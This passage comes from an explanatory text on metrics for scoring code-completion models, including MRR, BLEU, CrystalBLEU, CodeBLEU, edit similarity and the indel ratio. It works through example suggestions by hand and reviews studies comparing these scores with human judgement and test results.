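The CT3 paper calls variables and literals the two most relevant completions in practice. The Visual Studio recordings don't support this, since method calls were by far the most common request there and every completion was a name rather than a literal. CT3 still helps, because a reader who cares about method calls can look up that score directly. But it can't show which methods developers find hard to remember, which takes recordings of real use. Zhou and colleagues tested on recordings of the menu choices made by Facebook's developers. They also cited earlier work in which training on such recordings improved accuracy by 12.8%.

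### Where MRR remains in use

MRR has become less common as completion has moved from single tokens to whole lines. *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation* (2022) still used it for next-token completion, and also for code search, where a user types a description and gets back a list of code snippets. MRR suits search because the user sees a list. For whole lines, *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?*, *CARET* and *CIDR*, all from 2026, report exact match. The review that Alizadeh and colleagues used in 2026 lists MRR among the most common completion measures, but a review pools older papers with newer ones, so it is weak evidence of current practice.

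Some researchers report top-k accuracy at several values of k instead of MRR. The survey *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (Heumüller and Ortmeier, 2025) describes a 2019 system that rewrote code as a reviewer would want it. Its exact-match accuracy was 16% for the first suggestion and 36% for the first ten. MRR would have combined these results into one number between 18% and 26%, and readers could not have recovered either figure from it.

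MRR could also be used to score the code search that completion tools run out of developers' sight. *Towards an Understanding of Context Utilization in Code Intelligence* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how tools for large projects first search the project for related code and pass what they find to the model. The search results are ranked, so if the missing line calls a particular function, a tester can use MRR to measure how high that function's definition appears. A definition ranked second gets half the score of one ranked first, but the model usually receives several results at once, so the lower rank matters much less than that.

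## BLEU: how many short runs of tokens are shared

BLEU gives partial credit when a single answer is partly right, whereas MRR gives it when the right answer is too low in a list. Kishore Papineni and three colleagues published BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy") in 2002 as a cheap substitute for human judges of machine translation, and researchers later borrowed it for code. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) lists 13 code-generation projects from 2016 to 2022, ten of which reported BLEU.

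BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. In the `average` reference, `return sum` is a 2-gram and `len ( values )` is a 4-gram. The standard version, often written BLEU-4, uses runs of one to four tokens.

### Working out the score by hand

The calculation starts with precision, the share of the suggestion's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Precision is calculated separately for n-grams of one, two, three and four tokens. Repetition could inflate it. If a model wrote `values` ten times in a row, every token would occur in the reference and the 1-gram precision would be 10/10. BLEU therefore "clips" the count, so each n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The reference contains `values` twice, so the clipped precision is 2/10.

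The tester then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions by multiplying them and taking the fourth root of the product. If any precision is 0, the score is 0.

Precision doesn't fall when code is missing, so BLEU also needs a brevity penalty ($BP$) for suggestions that are shorter than the reference. If $p_n$ is the clipped precision for n-grams of length $n$, $c$ is the number of tokens in the suggestion and $r$ is the number in the reference, then

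$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

Suggestion 4, `return sum(values) // len(values)`, has ten tokens, and only the sixth is wrong.

- Nine of its ten 1-grams match, all except `//`, so $p_1$ = 9/10.
- Two of its nine 2-grams contain the wrong token (`) //` and `// len`), so $p_2$ = 7/9.
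- Three of its eight 3-grams contain it (`values ) //`, `) // len` and `// len (`), so $p_3$ = 5/8.
- Four of its seven 4-grams contain it (`( values ) //`, `values ) // len`, `) // len (` and `// len ( values`), so $p_4$ = 3/7.

The product is 0.1875 and its fourth root is 0.658. The suggestion is as long as the reference, so there is no brevity penalty and BLEU is 0.658.

Suggestion 3, `return sum(values) / len(value)`, also has ten tokens, one of them wrong, but the wrong one is second from the end, so only two 3-grams and two 4-grams contain it. The precisions are 9/10, 7/9, 6/8 and 5/7, and BLEU is 0.783.

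The two scores differ only because a mistake in the middle of a line breaks more n-grams than a mistake near the end. With one wrong token in this ten-token line, BLEU is 0.880 if the token is first or last and 0.658 if it is one of the middle four. The position of the mistake has little to do with how bad it is, since a developer can fix either suggestion by typing or deleting one character.

Suggestion 6, `return sum(values)`, has only five tokens. All its n-grams occur in the reference, so all four precisions are 1 and its BLEU score equals the brevity penalty, $e^{1-10/5}$ = 0.368. BLEU has no separate penalty for suggestions that are too long, but extra tokens lower the precisions. The correct line followed by ten tokens that don't occur in the reference scores about 0.46, so BLEU also depends on where the tester cuts off the output.

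### Zeros, spaces and averages

Suggestion 5, `return mean(values)`, shares four of its five tokens with the reference, two of its four 2-grams and one of its three 3-grams. Neither of its 4-grams matches, so its BLEU score is 0, the same as for random characters.

Short lines can easily score 0. Evtikhiev and Sokolov give the example of a seven-token reference and a suggestion with only the fourth token wrong. Every 4-gram in the suggestion contains that token, so it scores 0 even though six of its seven tokens are right. The Python references in *CodeXGLUE* average 6.56 tokens, so one wrong token in the middle of a typical line is enough for a 0.

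Testers avoid these zeros by smoothing, which adjusts the counts so that no precision is 0. One common method adds 1 to the numerator and the denominator for every n above 1. Suggestion 5's precisions become 4/5, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, with a geometric mean of 0.532. Multiplying by the brevity penalty of 0.368 gives a BLEU of 0.196.

| Suggestion | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | $BP$ | BLEU | BLEU, smoothed |
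|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `return sum(values) / len(values)` | 10/10 | 9/9 | 8/8 | 7/7 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2. `return sum(values)/len(values)` | 10/10 | 9/9 | 8/8 | 7/7 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3. `return sum(values) / len(value)` | 9/10 | 7/9 | 6/8 | 5/7 | 1 | 0.783 | 0.805 |
| 4. `return sum(values) // len(values)` | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 1 | 0.658 | 0.700 |
| 5. `return mean(values)` | 4/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0/2 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.196 |
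| 6. `return sum(values)` | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

Smoothing raises Suggestion 5's BLEU score, but the suggestion still ranks last, even though only Suggestions 1, 2 and 5 could be correct.

In the table, names, brackets and operators are separate tokens. Splitting at spaces instead gives very different scores. The reference has four tokens: `return`, `sum(values)`, `/` and `len(values)`. Suggestion 2, which lacks the spaces around the slash, has two: `return` and `sum(values)/len(values)`. They share no 2-gram, so the score falls from 1 to 0. Smoothing raises it to 0.26, but mostly as an artifact, because Suggestion 2 has no 3-grams or 4-grams and adding 1 turns those 0/0 counts into 1/1. The reference's only 4-gram is now the whole line, so BLEU without smoothing works much like exact match, and Suggestions 3 to 6 also score 0.

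Splitting code into smaller pieces tends to raise BLEU because it produces more tokens, as Applis (2022) points out in *BLEU it All Away!*. Language models often split a name such as `values` into `value` and `s`. If the tester scores these pieces as separate tokens, Suggestion 3's score rises from 0.783 to 0.835, because it is missing a one-letter token instead of having a wrong name.

The last setting is how to combine many test cases. Papineni's original method, corpus BLEU, adds up the matching n-grams over the whole test set and divides by the total number of n-grams, then applies one brevity penalty at the end. Sentence BLEU scores each case separately, and the tester averages the results. Suppose the six suggestions were a model's answers in six test cases:

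| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of sentence BLEU, no smoothing | 0.635 |
| Average of sentence BLEU, add-one smoothing | 0.678 |
| Corpus BLEU | 0.687 |

The highest and lowest scores differ by more than five points on the 0-to-100 scale that most papers use, and researchers have claimed progress on smaller gaps than that. Heumüller and Ortmeier looked for these settings in 24 papers on automating code review. They seldom found them in the papers themselves but could usually find them in the code published alongside. They recommend standard software such as sacrebleu, which makes the settings easier to report and reproduce.

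### Code that looks similar because it is code

Unrelated Java files share a lot of text, such as `public static void`, `) {` and `;`. *CrystalBLEU* argues that these trivially shared n-grams make it hard for BLEU to distinguish similar programs from programs that only share a language. Applis reports a measurement by the same researchers that two randomly chosen passages of English literature have a BLEU score of about 20 out of 100, while two randomly chosen pieces of Java have about 40. A model that scores 45 on long pieces of Java is therefore only about 5 points above the baseline for unrelated code. For single lines the baseline is probably lower, since two random lines rarely share four tokens in a row.

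CrystalBLEU, the score that the paper introduces, removes the shared n-grams before counting. The tester counts every n-gram of one to four tokens in a large body of code in the same language and lists the $k$ most frequent. BLEU then ignores the listed n-grams in both the numerator and the denominator. For example, if the list contains `return`, `(` and `)`, Suggestion 5 has only `mean` and `values` left to compare, and its 1-gram precision drops from 4/5 to 1/2. Suggestion 6 keeps a precision of 1, because `sum` and `values` both occur in the reference.

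The researchers found that CrystalBLEU distinguished similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times more effectively than BLEU and an earlier variant for code. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) explains that they measured this by dividing the average score for pairs of programs that do the same thing by the average for pairs that don't. This ratio can exaggerate an improvement. If equivalent pairs average 0.6 and the rest 0.3, the ratio is 2, but squaring every score would roughly double it without changing how the pairs rank. The result therefore shows that CrystalBLEU removes much of the background similarity, but not necessarily that it ranks suggestions better.

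It also adds a setting, $k$, the number of common n-grams to remove. The code published with *CrystalBLEU* uses $k$ = 500, and *David vs. Goliath* gives 100 to 1,000 as the best range for Java and C++. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) used 50. Scores computed with different lists of removed n-grams aren't comparable. A short line may also have few n-grams left after the removal.

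CrystalBLEU also only compares text. Applis gives an example that no list of common n-grams would solve: `return ( a + b) == ( b - a );` against the same line with the plus and minus swapped. The two lines test different conditions. Applis writes that the pair has a nearly perfect BLEU score, which is true for BLEU on single tokens, where the score is exactly 1. With runs of up to four tokens, the score is about 0.50 because BLEU-4 is sensitive to order, but that is still high for a wrong condition.

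Shared text causes even more trouble when the model edits existing code, since most of the file doesn't change. *Excision Score* (Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues, 2025) shows that BLEU then mostly measures the unchanged part. In one bug-fixing test from 2020, the weakest system scored 90.35 on BLEU, although it reproduced the programmer's fix in only 3% of cases and human judges gave it 1.4 out of 5. Heumüller and Ortmeier recommend exact match as the main score for this kind of task.

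### Adding syntax and data flow

That bug-fixing test comes from Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, who tried to repair BLEU by adding information about how code works. CodeBLEU is a weighted average of four scores:

- ordinary BLEU;
- a 1-gram score in which the language's keywords, such as `return` or `public`, count five times as much as other tokens;
- a syntax match, which parses both pieces of code into trees and measures what share of the reference's subtrees also occur in the suggestion, ignoring the names at the tips;
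- a data-flow match, which records where each variable gets its value and measures what share of those links the suggestion reproduces.

The main example in the CodeBLEU paper is a Java function that calculates a mean. The reference adds up an array in `x`, divides to get `y` and returns `y`. The suggestion is identical except that it returns `x`, the total. Its BLEU score is 95.47, and its syntax match is 100 because the syntax trees have the same shape. Only the data-flow match falls, since the returned value now comes from a different place. CodeBLEU also helps when a suggestion differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. BLEU then drops a long way, while the syntax and data-flow scores stay at 100.

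These additions help much less on a single line. The `average` reference doesn't assign any variable, and the line that defines `values` lies outside the gap, so the data-flow part has almost nothing to compare. The syntax part ignores the leaves of the syntax tree, so it probably doesn't distinguish `/` from `//` in Suggestion 4. Unlike BLEU and CrystalBLEU, CodeBLEU also needs a parser and a keyword list for every programming language.

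To test the score, Ren and colleagues asked ten programmers to rate code from 1 to 5 in three tasks: writing Java from a description, translating Java into C#, and fixing bugs. They then calculated the correlation between each metric and the ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line.

| Metric | Text to code | Translation | Bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
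| Exact match | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| Syntax match alone | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.967 |

All these correlations are very high because each one compares only a few averages, from four systems for the first two tasks and three for bug fixing, and the systems differed a lot in quality. Almost any sensible score would put a weak 2017-style network below a large pre-trained model. The table can't show whether CodeBLEU would separate two models of similar strength, or a good suggestion from a bad one. Syntax match alone beat the full combination on two of the three tasks, and Ren and colleagues recommend giving syntax and data flow 40% of the weight each instead of weighting all four parts equally.

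### How large a difference between models has to be

Evtikhiev and Sokolov, with two colleagues at the software company JetBrains, ran a more demanding test. Most of their data came from CoNaLa, a set of Stack Overflow questions with Python answers, nearly all one line long. The models had to write code from a description instead of completing existing code, but the answers were similar in length to completions.

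They collected answers to 472 questions from five models, the strongest being OpenAI's Codex. Sixteen people doing research in software engineering (the paper's introduction says twelve) then graded the answers without knowing where each came from. A grade of 0 meant that the code was irrelevant, 3 that it needed a slight change, and 4 that it solved the problem. On average, about 4.5 people graded each answer.

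The graders clearly preferred Codex, whose answers averaged 59.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, against 40.1 for the next best model. The two models' BLEU scores were nearly equal, at 33.0 and 33.1. One of the zero-value answers that inflated BLEU elsewhere was `set(['a','b','b'])`, which a weak model produced when asked to join a list of strings. It doesn't join anything and gets one letter wrong, but its BLEU score was 48.

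Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so the researchers built more. They took a real model's answers and replaced between 1% and 30% of the worst with the best-rated answers to the same questions, or the reverse. This gave about 80 models of slightly different quality. For each pair they checked whether the metric and the graders agreed on which model was better, or that neither was, counting a difference only if it held up in at least 95% of random resamplings of the test questions. The table shows how often they disagreed:

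| Gap between the two models' scores | BLEU | CodeBLEU | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | 85.5% | 80.9% | 64.7% |
| Significant, under 2 points | 2.7% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Significant, 2 to 5 points | 15.1% | 9.4% | 16.2% |
| Significant, 5 to 10 points | 12.0% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| Significant, over 10 points | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

The low figures in the second row are misleading because most pairs with such a small gap fell into the first row. The graders could usually separate two models that BLEU couldn't.

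On CoNaLa, a BLEU gap has to exceed about 10 points to meet the researchers' standard of agreeing with the graders in 95% of pairs. BLEU disagreed with the graders in 12% of pairs with gaps of 5 to 10 points, so the paper's advice to distrust gaps under five points is too lenient for BLEU. ChrF, which compares runs of one to six characters instead of tokens, did best overall, and the researchers recommend it over BLEU and CodeBLEU.

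The other dataset consisted of Python classes describing cards from the game Hearthstone, with four graders and only two original models. The general advice for this dataset was to require a two-point gap, but BLEU disagreed with the graders in 27% of pairs even when the gap was four points or more. This result deserves less weight because the graders couldn't reliably tell the two original models apart, and all the other models were mixtures of those two. CodeBLEU showed fewer significant differences than BLEU, with none in 356 of 435 pairs, but the graders found one in most of those 356.

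These figures come from 2022 and from models much weaker than today's, and the mixed models aren't independent of each other, so the exact thresholds may not carry over, though a threshold is surely still needed. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (Liguori, Improta and colleagues, 2022) found a similar weakness in 23 metrics applied to code for security testing. BLEU-4 was among the metrics that correlated least with human judgement, in both Python and assembly language. Versions of BLEU with shorter n-grams came closer to the human scores, presumably because one wrong token in a short snippet breaks so many of the 4-grams.

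### BLEU against working code

Recent studies have compared these scores with whether the code runs correctly. Jin and Hamdaqa (2025), in *CCCI*, had six language models complete 289 blocks of Java from a company's warehouse system. A block passed if it compiled and gave the right output in a test. Their method adds information about the project's data structures to the prompt, and with it the results were:

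| Model | BLEU-4 | CodeBLEU | Blocks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405b | 25.0 | 41.0 | 51.9% |
| Deepseek-3 | 23.6 | 41.7 | 28.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-coder-32b | 22.7 | 40.4 | 34.3% |
| Gemini-pro-1.5 | 22.1 | 38.0 | 64.0% |
| Claude-3.5-haiku | 21.1 | 34.5 | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.3 | 41.0 | 49.1% |

The models' ranking by BLEU is almost unrelated to their ranking by passing blocks (the rank correlation is 0.14, where 1 would mean the same order). Gemini produced the most working code but came fourth on BLEU and fifth on CodeBLEU. However, the BLEU scores span only 4.7 points, which is too narrow a range for ranking these models under Evtikhiev and Sokolov's advice. BLEU did reflect the large improvement from adding project information. Without that information, no model produced a passing block, and GPT-4o's BLEU score was 10.6 instead of 20.3.

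BLEU does worse at judging individual programs. In *CSSG*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a correct solution to a programming-contest problem with another correct solution and with an incorrect one, repeating this for about 27,000 such sets of three across C++, Python and Java. A useful score should be higher for the correct pair. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides it by the scores' typical spread; a value of 0.2 conventionally counts as small. BLEU averaged 0.04 and CodeBLEU 0.06. In Java, BLEU was slightly higher for the incorrect solutions. Their own metric, which compares graphs of how statements depend on each other, reached only 0.16. Contest problems are an unusually hard case because two people can solve one in completely different ways, while a missing line in an existing file leaves much less freedom.

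*Beyond BLEU* (2026) tests near-copies more closely. It evaluates a model that turns assembly code (a readable form of machine instructions) into higher-level code. A compiler then turns that code back into assembly. Programs whose recompiled assembly scored above 0.9 on BLEU frequently produced wrong results, and programs below 0.7 often produced right ones. In *CONCUR* (2026), which tests programs that do several things at once, correct programs had a median CodeBLEU of 0.536, but many incorrect ones scored higher. One small model, mistral:7b, had a CodeBLEU close to that of much stronger models, although almost none of its programs worked.

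*Delulu* (2026), the study most relevant to completion, reports a more favourable result. It has models fill gaps in existing code and runs the completed code. Across models, higher CodeBLEU scores went with higher pass rates, though not perfectly. This fits with the other evidence that a large difference in average BLEU or CodeBLEU usually reflects a real difference between models, but the score of one suggestion is a poor guide to whether it works.

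### Where researchers still report BLEU

In their 2026 experiments, Alizadeh and colleagues used exact match, edit similarity and unit tests, but not BLEU. Other recent completion papers also leave out BLEU. *SynthCoder* (2025), on filling gaps in the middle of a file, uses the same three scores, and *Completion by Comprehension* (2025) uses exact match, edit similarity and two scores based on names. *EyeMulator* (2025) reports exact match in its main tables and treats CodeBLEU and CrystalBLEU as extra scores.

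BLEU remains in use mainly where the missing code is long or hard to run. *In Line with Context* (2026) reports it beside exact match and edit similarity for completion inside whole projects. The paper doesn't use unit tests, partly because pass rates varied considerably from one run to the next. Jin and Hamdaqa used BLEU for blocks that models almost never reproduce exactly, so exact match would have been of little use. They left out short pieces of code because similarity scores were unreliably high on just a few lines.

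## Edit similarity: how many characters would have to change

Suggestion 4 has an extra slash, and its BLEU score falls to 0.658 because so many n-grams contain the wrong token. Edit similarity (ES) compares characters instead of tokens, so the extra slash lowers the score by only 3%. It is based on the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn the suggestion into the programmer's code.

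### Counting the changes

The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of characters you would have to insert, delete or substitute to turn one string into another. According to *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025), the mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced the measure in work on error-correcting codes, to compare a message sent over a noisy channel with the message that arrived. Linguists and biologists later used it to compare words and genetic sequences.

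There are far too many ways to edit one string into another to try them all, so programs fill in a table instead. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of the suggestion and the first $j$ characters of the reference. If one of the two is empty, the distance is the length of the other. Otherwise

$$D(i,j) = \min\big(1 + D(i-1,\,j),\;\; 1 + D(i,\,j-1),\;\; c + D(i-1,\,j-1)\big)$$

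The first option deletes the suggestion's latest character, and the second inserts the reference's latest character. The third pairs the two characters, with $c = 0$ if they are the same and $c = 1$ if one must replace the other. Each cell depends only on the cell directly above it, the cell directly to its left, and the cell diagonally above and to the left.

This is the table for a model that suggests `max` where the programmer wrote `min`:

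| | (empty) | m | i | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| m | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The distance, 2, is in the bottom right corner of the table. The two `m`s match, so the only edits are changing `a` to `i` and `x` to `n`. For a line of code, the table has about a thousand cells, which a computer fills almost instantly.

A distance of 14 would be a disaster for a line of 15 characters and trivial for a file of 10,000. Edit similarity therefore divides by the length of the longer string:

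$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{\text{Levenshtein distance}}{\max(\text{length of suggestion},\ \text{length of reference})}$$

Edit similarity runs from 0 to 1, and many papers multiply it by 100. For `max` and `min` it is 1 − 2/3, or 0.333. The same mistake lowers the score less in longer code, so `X.max(axis=0)` scores 0.846 against `X.min(axis=0)`, although one finds the largest value and the other the smallest. Lu and colleagues included a separate test of this distinction in CodeXGLUE, with 2,615 cases in which a model only has to choose between `max` and `min`.

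These are the results for the six suggestions:

| Suggestion | Length | Distance | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `return sum(values) / len(values)` | 32 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 2. `return sum(values)/len(values)` | 30 | 2 | 0.938 |
| 3. `return sum(values) / len(value)` | 31 | 1 | 0.969 |
| 4. `return sum(values) // len(values)` | 33 | 1 | 0.970 |
| 5. `return mean(values)` | 19 | 14 | 0.563 |
| 6. `return sum(values)` | 18 | 14 | 0.563 |

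Suggestion 2 runs correctly, but because it lacks two spaces, it scores lower than Suggestions 3 and 4, which are both broken. A tester can avoid this by first formatting both strings the same way. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues did something similar in IntelliCode Compose by rewriting all their code in a common style.

Suggestion 4 scores slightly higher than Suggestion 3 only because its extra character makes the longer string 33 characters instead of 32. A suggestion shorter than the reference can't match more characters than it has, so its ES is at most its own length divided by the reference's. Suggestion 6 reaches its limit of 18/32 because every character in it is right.

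### The case for reporting it beside exact match

Svyatkovskiy and colleagues argued in 2020 that exact match doesn't show how close a suggestion came, and that a partly matching suggestion could still be valid. They called edit similarity a critical metric because, they wrote, developers are often willing to accept an approximate match and correct it. Rejecting a long suggestion leaves a developer with more to type, and the suggestions their users accepted averaged 25 characters, with a quarter longer than 45.

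Their example is a model that suggests `AdamOptimizer` where the programmer wrote `GradientDescentOptimizer`. Both create an optimizer, the routine that adjusts a neural network during training, in the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Their point was that the model had understood what the developer wanted. The full reference is `tf.train.GradientDescentOptimizer()`, and the full suggestion is `tf.train.AdamOptimizer(learning_rate=0)` if the editor fills in its default of 0 where the model left the number blank.

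Exact match gives this suggestion 0. Edit similarity gives it only 0.359, because the distance is 25 and the longer string has 39 characters. That low score seems about right as a measure of typing. To repair the line, the developer deletes `Adam` and the argument, which total 19 characters, and types the 15 characters of `GradientDescent`. That takes 34 key presses, compared with 35 to type the whole line, though selecting a whole word before deleting it would save some. So the example is good evidence that a wrong suggestion can match the developer's intent, but not that such a suggestion saves much work.

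In CodeXGLUE, Lu and colleagues called edit similarity critical because it measures "how much effort it takes for developers to correct an error". A model's overall completion score there is the average of its next-token accuracy and its edit similarity on whole lines, over a Python and a Java dataset. Exact match is reported but doesn't count towards the overall score, so a model can move up the ranking without reproducing any more lines exactly.

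The argument for edit similarity is that a failed suggestion can save typing, and that it saves more when more of its characters are right. The second claim is weaker, because a developer has to find a mistake before fixing it. One key press would fix either suggestion 3 or suggestion 4, but suggestion 3 crashes as soon as someone runs it, while suggestion 4 returns a plausible wrong number that may go unnoticed for months.

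Svyatkovskiy and colleagues acknowledged that users tolerate some imperfections less than others. They singled out syntax errors, which are easy to find but which developers regard as "silly". A missing closing bracket, as in `return sum(values) / len(values`, lowers edit similarity by only 0.031, so they checked separately whether a parser accepted the file with the suggestion in place. It did for 93% of Python suggestions, and about half of the failures they looked at were unfinished statements. We would have to ask developers whether the effort they feel is proportional to the number of characters they change.

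### Why characters and not tokens

The same table works for tokens, counting each name, bracket or operator as one unit. Suggestion 2 then scores 1, which is an improvement. Suggestions 3 and 4 each have one wrong token out of ten and score 0.9.

But a token count penalizes every wrong name equally. `return sum(values) / len(x)` scores 0.9 on tokens, the same as Suggestion 3, although the developer has to replace `x` with a six-letter word and Suggestion 3 needs only an added `s`. On characters, the two lines score 0.813 and 0.969. People type characters, so characters are the more natural unit for a score meant to represent typing.

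Counting characters also removes the need to choose a tokenizer. Two testers may split `values` into tokens differently, which changes BLEU, but both will count six letters. They still have to agree on how to treat spaces and where to cut off the output.

Edit similarity is not always computed on characters. *RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) uses it to score the predicted line, but also computes it on tokens to search a project for the piece of code that the next line will need. Given the three lines before the gap and at least ten candidates, the token version ranked the right Python snippet first in 7.7% of the hardest cases, compared with 6.4% for random choice and 10.0% for Jaccard similarity, which measures how many distinct tokens two pieces share and ignores their order. Edit distance depends heavily on order, which helps much less for finding related code than for comparing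 two versions of one line.

### Two formulas with one name

Some software calculates a related score called the indel distance, short for "insertions and deletions", which doesn't allow substitutions. Replacing a character counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. *Multilingual Entity Linking Using Dense Retrieval* (2024), which used indel distance to match names, gives the example of `floor` and `flower`. Their indel distance is 3, because you delete one `o` and insert `w` and `e`. Their Levenshtein distance is 2, because you can substitute `w` for the second `o` and then insert `e`.

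Indel distances can be larger, so the formula divides by the sum of the two lengths instead of the longer one:

$$\text{indel ratio} = 1 - \frac{\text{indel distance}}{\text{length of suggestion} + \text{length of reference}}$$

This ratio is twice the length of the longest common subsequence, divided by the sum of the two strings' lengths. The longest common subsequence is the longest series of characters that occurs in both strings in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. For `floor` and `flower` it is `flor`, so the ratio is 8/11, or 0.727. Their edit similarity is 0.667.

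The indel ratio has its own attraction, because it is an F1 score, like the one for names but counted on shared characters. It is never lower than edit similarity, and it is often much higher when the two strings differ in length:

| Code compared with its reference | ES | Indel ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2. `return sum(values)/len(values)` | 0.938 | 0.968 |
| 3. `return sum(values) / len(value)` | 0.969 | 0.984 |
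| 4. `return sum(values) // len(values)` | 0.970 | 0.985 |
| 5. `return mean(values)` | 0.563 | 0.706 |
| 6. `return sum(values)` | 0.563 | 0.720 |
| The `AdamOptimizer` line | 0.359 | 0.568 |

The last row has the largest gap. When a substitution counts as one change, the edit with the fewest changes overwrites most of the word `Optimizer` letter by letter, even though both lines contain it. When a substitution counts as two changes, as in indel distance, the shortest edit aligns the two copies of `Optimizer` and keeps them, which is closer to what a developer would do.

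Both formulas are in use under similar names. RapidFuzz, a Python library for comparing strings, describes its function `fuzz.ratio` as the normalised indel similarity, on a scale of 0 to 100. In its example, comparing `this is a test` with `this is a test!` gives 96.55, which is 100 × (1 − 1/29). Edit similarity would be 100 × (1 − 1/15), or 93.33. *edit sim*, a short script that accompanies a dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, calculates the Levenshtein distance and divides it by the length of the longer string.

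Research papers often don't specify how they count substitutions or which length they divide by. CodeXGLUE describes edit similarity as the number of single-character edits between two strings, and RepoBench follows CodeXGLUE. CrossCodeEval just names edit similarity in its list of metrics. To find out how a score was computed, the reader has to check which function the scoring code calls.

The choice of formula can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model stops slightly too early and writes `return sum(values`, while another writes `return max(prices) - min(prices)`, a different calculation on a variable that doesn't exist in the file. The second line scores higher on edit similarity (0.563 to 0.531), but the first scores higher on the indel ratio (0.694 to 0.594). For a suggestion that is correct but cut short, the indel ratio is up to 0.17 higher than edit similarity, so models that tend to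 stop early gain the most from it. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same formula.

### What a score of 0.56 can mean

The line about prices has the same edit similarity as Suggestions 5 and 6. All three score exactly 0.5625:

- `return mean(values)` is correct if the file imports `mean`, and needs no change at all.
- `return sum(values)` is a correct start. The developer types the remaining 14 characters.
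- `return max(prices) - min(prices)` is useless. It has the same length and brackets as the reference, and 18 of its 32 characters happen to agree.

The score alone doesn't show which of these the model wrote. Even as a measure of typing, it doesn't rank the first two sensibly. If `mean` isn't available, the developer has to delete it and type `sum(values) / len`, which takes 21 key presses. The Levenshtein distance is only 14 because it counts a shorter sequence of edits that nobody would follow. That sequence keeps the `m` of `mean` as the last letter of `sum`, the `a` as part of `values` and the `n` as the end of `len`, then inserts 13 characters and substitutes one.

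Swapping the suggestion and the reference also leaves edit similarity unchanged, so the metric counts missing and surplus characters the same way. A developer can usually delete 14 unwanted characters at the end of a line in one action, but has to type or otherwise obtain 14 missing ones. The formula does give the overlong suggestion a higher score, 0.696 against 0.563 for the short one, but only because its extra length increases the divisor.

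Even unrelated text rarely scores 0. *Assessing evaluation procedures for individual researchers* (2015), a study of academic hiring in Italy that used the measure to compare documents, reports that two random strings of characters have a normalised distance of about 0.9, or a similarity of 0.1. An English passage from the United States Declaration of Independence and an equally long Italian passage from Dante's *Divine Comedy* have a distance of less than 0.8, or a similarity above 0.2.

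Code has the same problem, and the baseline depends heavily on the line. `self.name = name.strip().lower()` is unrelated to the `average` reference but has the same length, 32 characters, and their edit similarity is 0.156. The line about prices, which shares the reference's arrangement of brackets and its `return`, reaches 0.563. Very short statements can match by accident. `i += 1` scores 0.333 against `x = []`, and 0.5 on the indel ratio, because both contain an equals sign and two spaces. A very short line scores near 0 against a long one because of the length limit.

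Even a very weak model can score well above zero on edit similarity. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues compared their neural network with an n-gram model that looked only at the previous two tokens. On Python, the n-gram model scored 37.8% and the neural network scored 86.7%, a little more than twice as high. If a nearly useless model scores about 37.8%, most of the usable range lies above that, and the improvement is larger than the ratio suggests.

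In CrossCodeEval, Ding and colleagues report an average edit similarity of 61.08% for StarCoder on the Python test where it saw only the current file and scored 8.8% on exact match. Each exact match counts as 100%, so the other suggestions must have averaged about 57%. Some of them were surely near misses that a developer could use. Others must have had roughly the right structure but the wrong function, since these cases depend on names defined in other files. The average doesn't show how many suggestions were of each kind.

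Averaging also distorts the score, because every test case counts equally whatever its length. Suppose a model gets a 5-character reference completely wrong and a 95-character one completely right. Its average edit similarity is 0.5, although it got 95% of the characters right. A tester who cares about the total amount of typing can instead divide the total distance by the total length and subtract the result from 1, which gives 0.95 here.

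### When the model rewrites code that is already there

The baseline rises much further when the model edits existing code. Suppose a developer wants to change `return sum(values)` to `return sum(values) / len(values)`. An editing model may receive a window of code around the cursor and return the whole window with its changes made. If the reference window has 1,000 characters and the model changes nothing, its output is only 14 insertions away from the reference. Its edit similarity is 0.986, compared with 1 for making the edit exactly.

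Gruzinov and colleagues explain why edit similarity shares a weakness they found in BLEU. Both scores are computed without the original code, so they can't separate what the model changed from what it copied. If the edit stays the same size while the unchanged part grows, edit similarity approaches 1 however wrong the edit is.

Their remedy, Excision Score, compares three texts: the original $O$, the reference $A$ and the model's version $B$. It finds $L$, the longest common subsequence of all three, removes it from each, and scores what remains:

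$$\text{Excision Score}(A, B; O) = \text{SARI}(A \setminus L,\ B \setminus L,\ O \setminus L)$$

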